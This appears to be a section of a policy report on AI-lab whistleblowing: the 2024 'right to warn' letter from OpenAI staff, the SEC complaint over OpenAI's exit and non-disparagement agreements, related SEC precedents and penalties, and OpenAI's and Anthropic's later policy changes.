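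Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, by a journalist who had worked extensively with whistleblowers, says that almost all of them had tried an official channel before going to the media or legislators. This is one reporter's experience, but it gives some reason to doubt that staff given such a right would go straight to the press.

Achiam also called the proposed policy "underdefined". The signatories' list of risks runs from entrenched inequality and misinformation to human extinction. Saunders defined a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing or could cause harm, so almost any complaint about a product could qualify. Saunders did exclude some things, such as an employee's negative posts about her manager that are unrelated to the system she is developing, and he expected companies to settle further details when they put the principles into practice.

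Hilton wanted a broad definition because he hoped to attract people who worry about fairness as well as people who worry about catastrophe. He said the issues did not belong to "any one flavor of risk or harm". A tighter definition could exclude the risk that several signatories care about most, which is loss of control over a system that nobody has built yet. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that senators introduced in 2025, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Bullock and Arnold expect that wording to leave out highly speculative future harms, and loss of control could easily fall into that category.

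Staff may also be wrong about the danger. Kokotajlo put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%, a figure that many AI researchers would reject. Someone who believes it could think almost any leak worthwhile if it reduced the risk slightly. The anonymous process would help, because an independent expert could examine a concern before the public heard it. After a disclosure, other people can look at the same facts and conclude that the employee is mistaken, although the company cannot make a published secret confidential again.

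In response to the letter, OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held told the New York Times that the company already had "avenues for employees to express their concerns", including its anonymous hotline. OpenAI also pointed to the Safety and Security Committee it had formed in late May. In the statements the press reported, Held did not commit the company to any of the letter's four principles. Google declined to comment to the New York Times, and Google DeepMind did not respond to TIME.

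A hotline is much less useful to an employee whose managers know about a problem and have decided to go ahead than to one whose managers are unaware of it. Saunders told TIME that Altman felt the need to sit on every group that might oversee him, including the board and the new committee. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed that spring, said the company had formally warned him for sharing a security memo with the board. OpenAI's channels were evidence that it would listen to some concerns, but none provided the route to regulators and an independent organisation that the signatories had requested.

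Several commentators were instead disappointed that the signatories had revealed so little. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, had expected the letter to warn about AI, but it was about contracts. In *The Open Letter*, he wrote that the signatories should simply speak up and accept the consequences, since they were clever people who could always find other work or write books. Casey Newton complained more mildly in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that the allegations were thin and the signatories were vague about what safe development would look like.

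Newton also acknowledged that the signatories' agreements might forbid them to say more, but people with nothing to reveal could say the same. Nanda removed some of the ambiguity in his own case by stating that he had nothing he currently wanted to warn about at his present or former employers. He signed because he thought any company trying to build AGI should have to earn public trust, and because he did not want the letter to single out OpenAI. The argument for a right to warn does not require that anyone already has a scandal to disclose. Lessig compared the right to a fire alarm, which a school can want before there is a fire.

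Hammond's advice would be hard for people with families and mortgages to follow. Hammond also overlooks what some of them had already given up or risked. Kokotajlo had given up what he believed was most of his family's wealth. Saunders had signed the exit agreement, and although OpenAI had told him it did not intend to enforce the agreement, he told TIME that speaking to its reporters might cost him access to equity worth millions of dollars.

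### The signatories as witnesses

Willingness to take such a risk is good evidence that Kokotajlo and Saunders were sincere, but weaker evidence that they were right. Their statements to the press and the Senate mix events they took part in, things they heard from others and judgements about OpenAI's character, which deserve different amounts of trust.

Kokotajlo's most specific allegation in June 2024 was second-hand. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. He told the New York Times that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He said the board later learned of the tests and did nothing to stop a wider release.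 Microsoft's spokesperson disputed this at the time and said the tests had not used any OpenAI model. The companies' records could settle the disagreement, but newspaper readers had only the two conflicting accounts.

In 2023, Kokotajlo urged Altman to "pivot to safety" and spend more effort on guarding against risks. By his account, Altman claimed to agree, but little changed afterwards. Kokotajlo can testify to the conversation firsthand, but how much changed is partly a matter of opinion. His later estimate for Fortune (2024) of how many AGI safety staff remained is more useful in this respect, because OpenAI could have produced its own figures if he was wrong.

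Assessments of Altman's character are harder to check. Saunders thought Altman was "very uncomfortable with oversight and accountability". Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, two directors who joined the board after Altman's return, wrote that they had found him "highly forthcoming". Neither side was neutral, but both accounts could be honest, since a chief executive may behave differently towards a new board than towards the one that dismissed him.

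Saunders's account of the security vulnerabilities is the strongest testimony any named signatory gave in 2024. He worked at OpenAI for three years and described access that he himself had. His claim is also specific enough for an investigator to check against the company's records. He also told senators that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigorous testing, a broader judgement that others at the company might have disputed. The security claim concerns the period before he left in February 2024, so OpenAI may have fixed the problem by the time he testified.

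Together, the signatories described a company whose procedures they did not trust. TheWrap's *AI Employees Should Have a ‘Right To Warn’ About Looming Trouble* similarly concludes that safety staff had left OpenAI because they were uneasy about how it operated, not because of a secret, unsafe breakthrough. Insiders are well placed to notice that a review never slows anything down, but they have no such advantage in estimating whether AI will cause a catastrophe, which depends on technology that does not exist yet.

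The letter is also weak evidence of what most staff thought. Only four current OpenAI employees signed it, and others may have declined because they feared retaliation, disagreed with the fourth principle or were not interested. Korbak, Wang and Balesni report in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees signed a later petition, Pacing the Frontier. That petition had a different purpose, so the difference does not measure a change in opinion, but it does suggest that a few signatures are a poor guide to how many employees have concerns.

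Readers also attributed more to the signatories than they had written. In a July 2024 letter to Altman, Warren and Trahan (2024), a US senator and a representative, wrote that the group had announced in its open letter that it had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". The quotation comes from the email in which Kokotajlo told his team he was leaving, and does not appear in the open letter. Nanda, who also signed the open letter, had said explicitly that he was not making a specific criticism of anyone.

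## The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In June 2024, the month of the open letter, one or more current or former OpenAI employees complained to the SEC about the company's contracts. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, then sent a seven-page letter, dated 1 July, to the agency's chair, Gary Gensler. Whistleblowers gave a copy of the letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. His office gave it to reporters, and The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) revealed its contents on 13 July.

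Only the letter, which gives a lawyer's description of the evidence, is public. *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from Kohn's law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, says the complaint and the contracts attached to it must stay confidential to protect the whistleblowers and the investigation. Kohn was writing to persuade, and his *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (2024) calls the agreements "clear violations" of federal law. But his main claims are about the wording of contracts, and readers can check some of them against the OpenAI contracts that Vox had already published.

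OpenAI made its best-known concession before the complaint, releasing most former employees from the non-disparagement clause on 23 May. Kohn still wanted the SEC to investigate the old agreements and review whether the company's changes complied with the agency's rules.

### Why a securities regulator could act

The SEC has a rule against discouraging people from contacting it, which applies to companies in any industry. The agency has no special expertise in dangerous AI models, and no US agency was responsible for AI safety in 2024.

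After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress used the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to set up a programme that rewards and protects people who report securities violations. The SEC adopted Rule 21F-17 to support the programme, and the rule took effect in August 2011. Paragraph (a) forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" someone from contacting the SEC's staff directly about a "possible securities law violation", including by "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement".

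Most of this wording favours employees. A company can break the rule without suing anyone, because "any action" is enough. The violation need only be "possible", so the employee does not have to be right about it. But the rule covers only communications with the SEC's staff about securities law.

The words "no person" also matter because OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in 2024. It had raised money from investors and paid its staff partly in equity, and a private company that deceives the people who buy stakes in it can commit securities fraud. In September 2023, the SEC applied the rule to a privately held energy and technology business, sanctioning it for separation agreements that made some departing employees waive whistleblower awards, according to Stradley Ronon's *SEC Brings First Settled Enforcement Action Finding Client and Customer Release Agreement*.

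Kohn also argued that President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which told federal agencies to enforce existing law against harms from AI, required the SEC to police AI companies' contracts. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The rule did not depend on the order, but the SEC lost one reason to give AI companies priority.

### The four alleged violations

Kohn alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. A promise not to criticise a company to any third party seems to cover a complaint to a regulator, and an employee without a lawyer might well read it that way.

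Kohn cited Brink's, which transports cash, as a precedent. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of The Brink's Company* (2022), new employees had to promise not to give confidential information to any third party without an executive's written permission. In April 2015, an outside lawyer told the company's legal departments about the SEC's first case under the rule and sent them wording that would protect whistleblowers. About a week later, lawyers in the Texas office revised the contract but left out that wording, and they added a clause that made anyone who broke the agreement pay $75,000 plus the company's legal fees. Brink's used that version for four years and paid a $400,000 penalty.

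OpenAI's staff stood to lose much more, since Kokotajlo's equity alone was worth more than twenty times $75,000. But the precedent is imperfect because the Brink's clause restricted disclosing confidential information, not criticism. The General Release that Vox published also let former staff file charges with government agencies and give them information, and OpenAI could have argued that this exception covered the SEC. Kohn's complaint concerned employment and severance agreements more widely, so his exhibits may include a contract without this exception.

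Kohn also alleged that staff needed OpenAI's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. Nicodemus's *Employees accuse OpenAI of illegal NDAs blocking whistleblower rights*, published in the trade publication Compliance Week, reported a related allegation that staff had to notify the company when they communicated with regulators. Either requirement would reveal a whistleblower's identity to OpenAI before the regulator had received any information.

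Kohn cited four SEC cases in support of this allegation, including the one against Brink's. The earliest, which his own firm had brought, involved KBR, a Houston company that investigated complaints from its employees. Its investigators had witnesses sign a statement that they would not discuss their interviews without the law department's permission, and that they could lose their jobs if they did. *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015) acknowledged that the SEC knew of no employee whom the statement had stopped from contacting the agency, and of no attempt by KBR to enforce it. The SEC still found a violation, because the wording itself impeded reports, and KBR paid $130,000.

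Guggenheim Securities, a New York brokerage, had a more explicit ban. Its compliance manual prohibited staff from "initiating contact with any Regulator without prior approval" from its legal or compliance department. The SEC (2021) fined it $208,912.

BlueLinx, an Atlanta distributor of building products, used wording closer to that of a typical exit agreement. Some of its severance contracts required former employees to get written consent before disclosing confidential information, while others required them to notify the legal department if the law compelled them to disclose it. The SEC objected that such terms made people choose between identifying themselves as whistleblowers and risking their severance pay (*In the Matter of BlueLinx Holdings Inc*, 2016). It fined the company $265,000, a penalty that also covered a waiver of whistleblower awards.

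The General Release required former OpenAI staff to tell the human resources department if a court ordered them to disclose information, a requirement similar to the BlueLinx notice clause. It did not clearly require them to get consent before going to an agency on their own initiative. Without Kohn's exhibits, outsiders cannot tell which OpenAI contract required that consent.

Kohn objected to OpenAI's demand that staff keep the agreements themselves confidential. If an agreement breaks the SEC's rule, its text is evidence of the violation, and staff who have promised to keep it secret might withhold that evidence from the regulator.

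The case he cited concerned customers rather than employees. From 2020 to 2023, J.P. Morgan Securities asked clients who received a credit or settlement of more than $1,000 to sign a confidential release. The release barred them from disclosing the dispute, the account or the existence of the agreement. It allowed them to answer questions from the SEC but not to contact it first. At least 362 clients signed, and the SEC (2024) imposed a penalty of $18 million.

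OpenAI's staff had likewise promised to keep the terms of the General Release secret "now and forever", so the published documents confirm the factual part of this allegation. The legal part is less certain because OpenAI's contract, unlike J.P. Morgan's, let people file charges with agencies on their own initiative. The SEC may also expect more from a large brokerage that it supervises directly than from an AI company.

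Kohn's best-supported allegation was that OpenAI made staff give up any whistleblower award. If a person's original information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million, the SEC can pay that person 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects. Under the General Release, former staff could file a charge but waived any money that might result.

BlueLinx had put almost the same terms in its contracts in 2013. The contracts named the SEC among the agencies a former employee could complain to, but required the employee to waive "any monetary recovery" from the complaint. About 160 people signed. The SEC found that BlueLinx had broken the rule by removing "critically important financial incentives" for coming forward.

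Waiving a reward can deter someone from reporting even if they remain free to talk. Congress created the awards because whistleblowing can end people's careers, and a person who has signed away the payment must take that risk without compensation. A company could object that the waiver impedes nothing, and the objection has some merit if "impede" means to block. For an award to match the $1.7 million in equity of someone in Kokotajlo's position, the SEC would have had to collect about $5.7 million if it paid the whistleblower 30 percent, or $17 million if it paid 10 percent.

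Kohn also told The Washington Post that OpenAI's agreements threatened staff with criminal prosecution under trade secret law if they reported violations to federal authorities. His firm suggested that the contracts might breach the Defend Trade Secrets Act, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024). Congress created an immunity for whistleblowers in that act in 2016. A contract that mentions the threat of prosecution but not the immunity could mislead staff, although an employer loses little by leaving it out.

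### How OpenAI could have defended itself

OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told The Washington Post that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that the company had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. In May, OpenAI had told former staff that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity.

None of these answers would have been a complete defence under the SEC's earlier decisions. Guggenheim's parent company had a code of conduct that expressly allowed reports to government agencies, with or without notice to the company. The SEC fined Guggenheim anyway, because the brokerage's own manual forbade what the code allowed and told staff to follow the stricter policy when two conflicted. The SEC also fined KBR, although the company had corrected its form and had apparently never enforced it.

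OpenAI would have had a better chance disputing the precedents themselves. All five companies settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no judge had to decide whether the agency was reading its rule correctly. In the KBR, BlueLinx and Brink's orders, the SEC added that its findings did not bind anyone else. The orders are good evidence of what the SEC considered illegal and what companies would pay to end a case, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would have lost in court, especially over clauses it never used and that contained an exception for government agencies.

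### What the whistleblowers wanted

Kohn asked the SEC to take four steps:

- Make OpenAI produce every employment, severance and investor agreement that contains a confidentiality clause, so that the agency could inspect them.
- Make OpenAI tell all past and current employees about the violations, and about their right to report to the SEC confidentially and anonymously.
- Fine OpenAI for each improper agreement.
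- Direct OpenAI to correct the "chilling effect" of its past practices.

The request to notify former staff was modest, since KBR, BlueLinx and Brink's had all agreed to do the same. Notification might have helped OpenAI's staff more than the fine, because people who had signed a contract in secret, with a week to decide, would have received written confirmation that they could talk to the SEC.

Kohn wanted the SEC to act even if OpenAI had reformed, because a penalty would deter other AI companies. The penalties in earlier cases make that deterrent look weak. The table adds Foot Locker, a shoe retailer that settled a similar case on 22 May 2026, as described in Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). The table's last column divides each penalty by the number of people affected. The estimate for Brink's uses the SEC's finding that the company hired 2,000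 to 3,000 people a year for four years.

| Company | People affected | Penalty | Penalty per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBR (2015) | Number unknown | $130,000 | Unknown |
| BlueLinx (2016) | About 180 former employees | $265,000 | About $1,500 |
| Guggenheim (2021) | More than 600 brokerage staff | $208,912 | Less than $350 |
| Brink's (2022) | 8,000 to 12,000 new employees | $400,000 | $33 to $50 |
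| J.P. Morgan Securities (2024) | At least 362 clients | $18 million | At most about $50,000 |
| Foot Locker (2026) | 148 former employees | $148,000 | $1,000 |

Even a penalty as large as J.P. Morgan's would have been a minor expense for OpenAI, which was worth about $80 billion. An order would have hurt the company mainly through bad publicity, and Vox's reporting had already brought it a good deal of that.

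Small penalties also leave little reward for people who report illegal contracts. Whistleblowers can receive an award only if the penalty exceeds $1 million, and of the six companies, only J.P. Morgan paid more than that. At Foot Locker's penalty per agreement, OpenAI would have needed more than 1,000 improper agreements for the whistleblowers to qualify.

Private lawsuits can cost a company more. The San Francisco lawyer Chris Baker told The Washington Post that he had won a $27 million settlement for Google employees in December 2023 over claims that the company's confidentiality agreements blocked whistleblowing and other protected activity.

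### Grassley's questions to OpenAI

Grassley had criticised restrictive confidentiality agreements for more than a decade, mostly in the federal government. His staff spoke to OpenAI's on 19 and 29 July 2024 and requested records. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman with three questions and asked for answers by 15 August:

1. Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its employment, severance, non-disparagement and confidentiality agreements? If so, he wanted copies of the new versions.
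2. How many requests had OpenAI received from employees since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities? For each one, he wanted to know which authority was involved, what the employee wanted to disclose, and whether OpenAI had allowed it.
3. How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced since 2023, and what were the basis and outcome of each?

The question about employees' requests was a good way to test the consent allegation. If OpenAI made staff ask permission, it should have had a record of their requests, and a refusal would have been far more damaging than an unused clause. A count of zero would have been harder to interpret, because employees might have had nothing to report, been afraid to ask, or contacted an agency without telling the company.

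Grassley's question about investigations also sought information that the SEC would not disclose. The agency told Business Insider that it does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists (*Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC*, 2024).

Grassley justified his questions partly by citing a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed safety testing of its GPT-4o model to meet a May launch date. OpenAI's Lindsey Held denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. None of Grassley's three questions concerned the tests, so OpenAI could have answered them all in full without revealing whether the staff who complained about GPT-4o were right.

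Grassley could request documents from OpenAI but could not compel the company to produce them by himself, because he was the senior Republican on the Senate Budget Committee while Democrats controlled the Senate.

### Safety warnings that the rule does not cover

Kohn argued that the SEC had to act because advanced AI might endanger humanity. But Rule 21F-17 protects communications about securities violations, and a model can be dangerous even if no one has deceived investors.

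If a researcher knew that OpenAI had skipped a safety test it had promised investors, they could plausibly report it to the SEC, because the company may have misled people buying a stake in it. The SEC would also have to consider whether the skipped test mattered to investors. It might matter if a disaster could expose the company to huge lawsuits, but investors might also have welcomed an earlier launch.

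If OpenAI had not misled anyone, she could still send her concerns to the SEC, but the agency's rule would probably not cover them and she could not expect an award.

Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) likewise describes an SEC that checks whether companies are telling the truth about their use of AI. The law firm advises clients to have evidence for their claims about what their AI can do, to avoid accusations of "AI-washing", or exaggerating a product's abilities. The SEC's programme is therefore a better fit for an employee who knows that a chatbot is worse than advertised than for one who thinks an accurately advertised model could help a terrorist.

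The rule does not protect a conversation with a journalist either. Whistleblower Network News correctly wrote that OpenAI's contracts stopped staff from sharing concerns with the public, but all four alleged violations concern reporting to federal authorities or the awards for doing so. Even if the SEC had accepted every allegation, OpenAI could have kept a lifelong ban on criticising it in the press, as long as the contract clearly exempted communication with regulators. The open letter called for much broader protection than that.

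A settlement might still have helped some people with no securities violation to report. BlueLinx had to add a paragraph to its contracts stating that former employees could communicate with any federal, state or local agency, and give it documents, without notifying the company. Brink's accepted similar wording. If an OpenAI contract had included that paragraph, a researcher could have reported the skipped test to whichever agency seemed most likely to understand it. OpenAI could still have fired a current employee for reporting it unless some other law protected her.

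### What the SEC has done since

No SEC action against OpenAI over its agreements had become public by late 2026. Kohn told The Washington Post in July 2024 that the agency had responded to the complaint, but a response can be just an acknowledgement. The newspaper could not determine whether the SEC had opened an investigation.

A settlement with OpenAI between January 2025 and May 2026 would very likely have been noticed. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) identifies the Foot Locker case as the first of its kind since January 2025 and since Paul Atkins became chair. The SEC may have investigated OpenAI and found too little, decided that the company's reforms were enough, or never opened a case. It usually investigates in private and can close a case without announcing it, so the lack of an announcement is not evidence that the contracts were lawful.

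The SEC as a whole has become less active in this area. Debevoise reported in March 2026 that the agency had put less emphasis on Rule 21F-17 and had awarded only $60 million to whistleblowers in the 2025 financial year. Bullock and Arnold put the total awarded since 2012 at more than $2.2 billion, an average of over $150 million a year. David Woodcock, who became enforcement director in May 2026, has said that he prefers "quality over quantity".

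The Foot Locker case shows that the SEC still enforces the rule. From at least July 2020 to June 2024, 148 departing employees, including senior executives and finance and legal staff, signed agreements that waived whistleblower awards in return for severance pay, according to the SEC's *In re Foot Locker* (2026). The agreements still allowed them to take part in an SEC investigation. Foot Locker had removed the waiver before the SEC contacted it, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026), and the SEC did not need proof that the clause had deterred anyone.

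That closely resembles Kohn's best-supported allegation against OpenAI, including the exception for taking part in investigations and the company's decision to change its contracts. The SEC under Atkins evidently still considers an award waiver illegal, though the penalty is now only $1,000 for each one. The agency generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so until spring 2029, a few months after the current presidential term ends, it could bring a case over agreements that OpenAI's staff signed in spring 2024.

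## What OpenAI and other developers changed

OpenAI rewrote its agreements without an order from any regulator. It made its largest concession on 23 May 2024, twelve days before the open letter appeared and more than a month before the date on Kohn's letter to the SEC.

### Six days in May

Vox published Piper's first article on Friday 17 May. The next day, Altman wrote on X that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and that OpenAI would not take it from people who refused to sign a separation agreement. His promise did not release former employees who had already signed from their contract's ban on criticising the company.

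On Wednesday 22 May, Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered questions about the clause at a weekly staff meeting, Bloomberg reported. Vox published the leaked documents the same day. On Thursday OpenAI released most former employees from the clause and said it would remove the wording from its exit papers.

The release had an effect within a day. On 24 May Hilton wrote on X that he had signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI over a year earlier. In the post, reproduced by Fortune (2024), he said he had also promised not to reveal the agreement and had signed only to keep his vested equity. He signed the open letter eleven days later.

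OpenAI made an exception for clauses that were "mutual", meaning the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. The General Release that Vox published contained no such promise, so the exception should not have affected anyone who signed that version. It more likely applied to people with enough bargaining power to negotiate their own terms.

OpenAI did not always mention the exception for mutual agreements. In August 2024 its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said that the company had voided the clauses "for all current and former employees", according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). But Kwon included the exception in a letter to senators that week, NDTV (2024) reported. OpenAI still had the exception in November 2025, when it answered a survey of AI developers, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator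 Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Without a count of the mutual agreements, outsiders cannot tell how many people they bind.

### What OpenAI told senators

Five senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024, nine days after the SEC complaint became public. They asked whether OpenAI would enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and whether it would give up other ways of penalising critics, such as keeping them out of tender offers.

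Kwon replied on 31 July. According to Warren and Trahan, he wrote that OpenAI had told employees in May that the clauses were void, and that in July it had sent a second message and updated the relevant documents. On 1 August Altman said on X that the company had also voided the provisions that let it cancel vested equity.

On tender offers, Kwon repeated that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, which did not answer the question. This is odd, because the company had a better answer. In June it had told employees that current and former staff could now take part equally in its annual tender offers, Fortune (2024) reported that December. Earlier offers had made it harder for former employees to take part and penalised those who joined competitors.

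That history fits poorly with what an OpenAI spokesperson told Vox in May, that former employees could historically sell at the same price wherever they worked. Both accounts could be true if the penalty was a lower cap on how much people could sell, but then the spokesperson left out that important fact.

OpenAI ran the SoftBank sale, at $210 a share, under the looser rules. This is useful evidence because it shows what the company did rather than what it promised. Still, the June change was to OpenAI's policy. The Aestas agreement had given OpenAI the power to decide who could sell, and Kwon did not tell the senators that the company had given up that power.

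Congress could not check the new contracts that summer either. Grassley's staff had asked for OpenAI's past and current agreements, but the company had not supplied them by 2 August, according to Press Herald. A week later Warren and Trahan asked for the updated documents and for copies of the May and July messages. Senators had only OpenAI's description of the new agreements, although the old ones were publicly available on Vox's website.

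### How the raising-concerns policy works

OpenAI set up its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, before the controversy. Kwon told the senators that the company had introduced it in March 2024, but OpenAI (2026) gives the date as April on its website. March may be when the company announced it.

In October 2024 OpenAI published its rules for the hotline, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024). The three-page policy had a serious gap. OpenAI promised to investigate alleged misconduct, but it referred concerns about "business or policy decisions", including product launches, to the teams that managed the subject. If an employee thought a lawful launch was reckless, her complaint could therefore go to the people responsible for the launch.

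The version in force in 2026 is much longer. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, has a separate category for AI safety concerns, which covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society.

Suppose the researcher whose company skipped a safety test works at OpenAI. She can now report it internally even if no law required the test, because the examples of reportable concerns in OpenAI's policy include gaps in red-teaming and failure to follow the company's Preparedness Framework. The policy is far broader than section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, under which she would have to suspect a violation of law. Contractors and interns may also use the policy.

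Former employees have less protection than current ones. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that former employees could use some of its reporting channels, but it listed only current employees and contractors as protected from retaliation. The 2026 policy likewise defines its users as people who work for OpenAI or provide services to it. Only the appendix for the European Union extends protection to former employees, where EU law requires it.

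The researcher can raise the matter in ordinary discussions, take it to OpenAI's Compliance team, or use the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages. If she stays anonymous, Compliance can send her questions through the line, and OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify her. The line's anonymity will not help much if only three people knew about the skipped test. In 2024 OpenAI also forbade staff to try to identify anyone who had used the line anonymously, a useful safeguard that the main text of the 2026 policy omits.

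OpenAI's response depends on how it classifies her report. If skipping the test was illegal or an intentional violation of company policy, it counts as misconduct. For misconduct reports, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, assigns an investigator, and normally provides an update within 30 days.

If OpenAI treats the report only as a safety concern, Compliance consults experts and asks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. Compliance can stop there or pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it. A well-informed decision by executives to accept the danger could pass this review.

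OpenAI's policy says employees may report to a government body at any time, such as the SEC, Congress or California's attorney general, without notifying the company in advance. That addresses the SEC complaint's allegations about consent and notice. But the policy doesn't mention whistleblower awards, so only the revised contracts would show whether OpenAI had dropped the waiver behind Kohn's best-supported allegation.

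OpenAI's policy lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" among its examples of misconduct. In the EU appendix, OpenAI acknowledges that the law may protect someone who goes to the press in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. A researcher in San Francisco gets no such exception. If she told a reporter about the skipped test without permission, she could be guilty of misconduct, even though the policy encourages her to report it inside the company.

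### Scoring OpenAI against the letter

OpenAI has not fully met any of the letter's four principles.

| Principle | Score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No agreements against risk-related criticism, and no loss of vested economic benefits | Partly met | OpenAI released most former staff, said it had voided the power to cancel equity, and opened tender offers to former staff. It kept mutual non-disparagement agreements. |
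| 2. A verifiably anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent organisation | Partly met | Staff can report anonymously, but Compliance decides whether the board hears of a safety concern. Staff must contact regulators themselves, and OpenAI names no independent organisation. |
| 3. Open criticism, including in public, with trade secrets protected | Partly met | OpenAI encourages internal debate and no longer routinely bans disparagement. Its confidentiality terms still restrict more than trade secrets. |
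| 4. No retaliation for sharing confidential risk information publicly after other processes fail | Not met | OpenAI treats media leaks as misconduct and makes no general exception for a failed internal process. |

The score for the first principle is the most debatable. OpenAI seems to have removed both the ban on criticism and the threat to equity for people who signed the standard exit agreement, and a generous reader could call that "met". But the signatories asked companies not to make or enforce any agreement that bans criticism, and a mutual agreement still stops former employees from criticising OpenAI, even if they got something in return.

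On the second principle, Saunders had wanted a process that did not require staff to trust the company to handle a concern by itself. OpenAI's hotline requires that trust unless the employee also contacts a regulator. On the third principle, a former employee can now call a launch reckless based on public facts. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its confidentiality clauses could still affect some public disclosures, so she might not be free to repeat what she heard in a meeting, even if a competitor would learn nothing from it.

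### Why OpenAI moved

Press reporting best explains why OpenAI released former staff on 23 May, before both the letter and the complaint. Altman apologised the day after Vox's first article, and the release came the day after the second.

Kwon told staff that his team had noticed the equity provision about a month before, which would mean that OpenAI had begun to correct itself in April, before the publicity. Even if that is right, the company knew about the problem for a month and did not tell former employees that their equity was safe until six days of publicity led it to do so.

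Given the timing of Kwon's account, Kokotajlo may have prompted the discovery by leaving in April without signing, but no public document connects the two events. His contribution to the reporting is clearer. He was a named source who believed he had given up most of his family's wealth, which made the threat hard to dismiss as unused boilerplate. Piper had also obtained the agreement and emails to other employees, so the story might have come out without him, though perhaps with less force.

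Publicity probably put pressure on OpenAI partly through its own staff. The company had just lost Sutskever and Leike, and its executives faced questions from employees who could expect to be given the same exit agreements when they left. Bloomberg reported that some employees objected to tying equity to silence.

The causes of the later steps are harder to separate. OpenAI opened its tender offers in June, after Vox reported that the company had threatened to exclude a former employee. That same month, the letter asked companies not to hinder "any vested economic benefit". Either the report or the letter could have prompted the change, or OpenAI may have decided on it in May. OpenAI updated its documents in July, the month the complaint became public, but without the exact day of the update, it is unclear which came first.

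Congress had a modest effect. After senators asked about OpenAI's promises, Kwon and Altman put them on the record, but mostly restated what the company had announced in May.

OpenAI published the policy in October 2024 after months of criticism from all these sources. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) links its publication to the controversy over non-disparagement. SB 53 probably prompted the 2026 revision, at least in part. OpenAI names the law in the text and directs staff to the California attorney general's hotline for reports under it. AIWI had sent OpenAI a critique of the old policy and judged that the new one wholly or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, but OpenAI said it had started the revision before the critique arrived.

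The letter itself appears to have had little influence. Its signatories asked for an independent organisation to receive concerns and protection for people who go public when other routes fail. Vox's reporting had not made either request urgent, and OpenAI has adopted neither.

### Anthropic's severance terms and reporting policy

In 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on LessWrong that his company had also included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had been removing them since 1 June. If so, it started nine days after OpenAI's release and three days before the letter. Anthropic announced the change only after LessWrong users had begun asking about its contracts.

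Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity, according to McCandlish. This matters because someone who turns down severance pay usually loses a few weeks' or months' salary that they had not yet earned, whereas OpenAI's staff stood to lose equity that might be most of their savings.

Secrecy was a problem at both companies. McCandlish wrote that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could reveal that they had signed one. A former employee replied that theirs had explicitly forbidden it. McCandlish then said that Anthropic did not deny offering confidential agreements, and that everyone was now free to disclose them. Outsiders need to know about such agreements to judge what former staff say about a company, because a hidden contract may be the reason a former employee speaks well of it or keeps quiet.

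McCandlish promised that Anthropic would not enforce past agreements against people who raised safety concerns. As written, this promise was narrower than OpenAI's release, which covered criticism of any kind, but Anthropic freed at least one former employee from the entire clause. Like OpenAI, Anthropic said it would honour mutual agreements. By November 2025 it was telling the Future of Life Institute that its agreements contained no restrictions that could deter staff from disclosing safety concerns.

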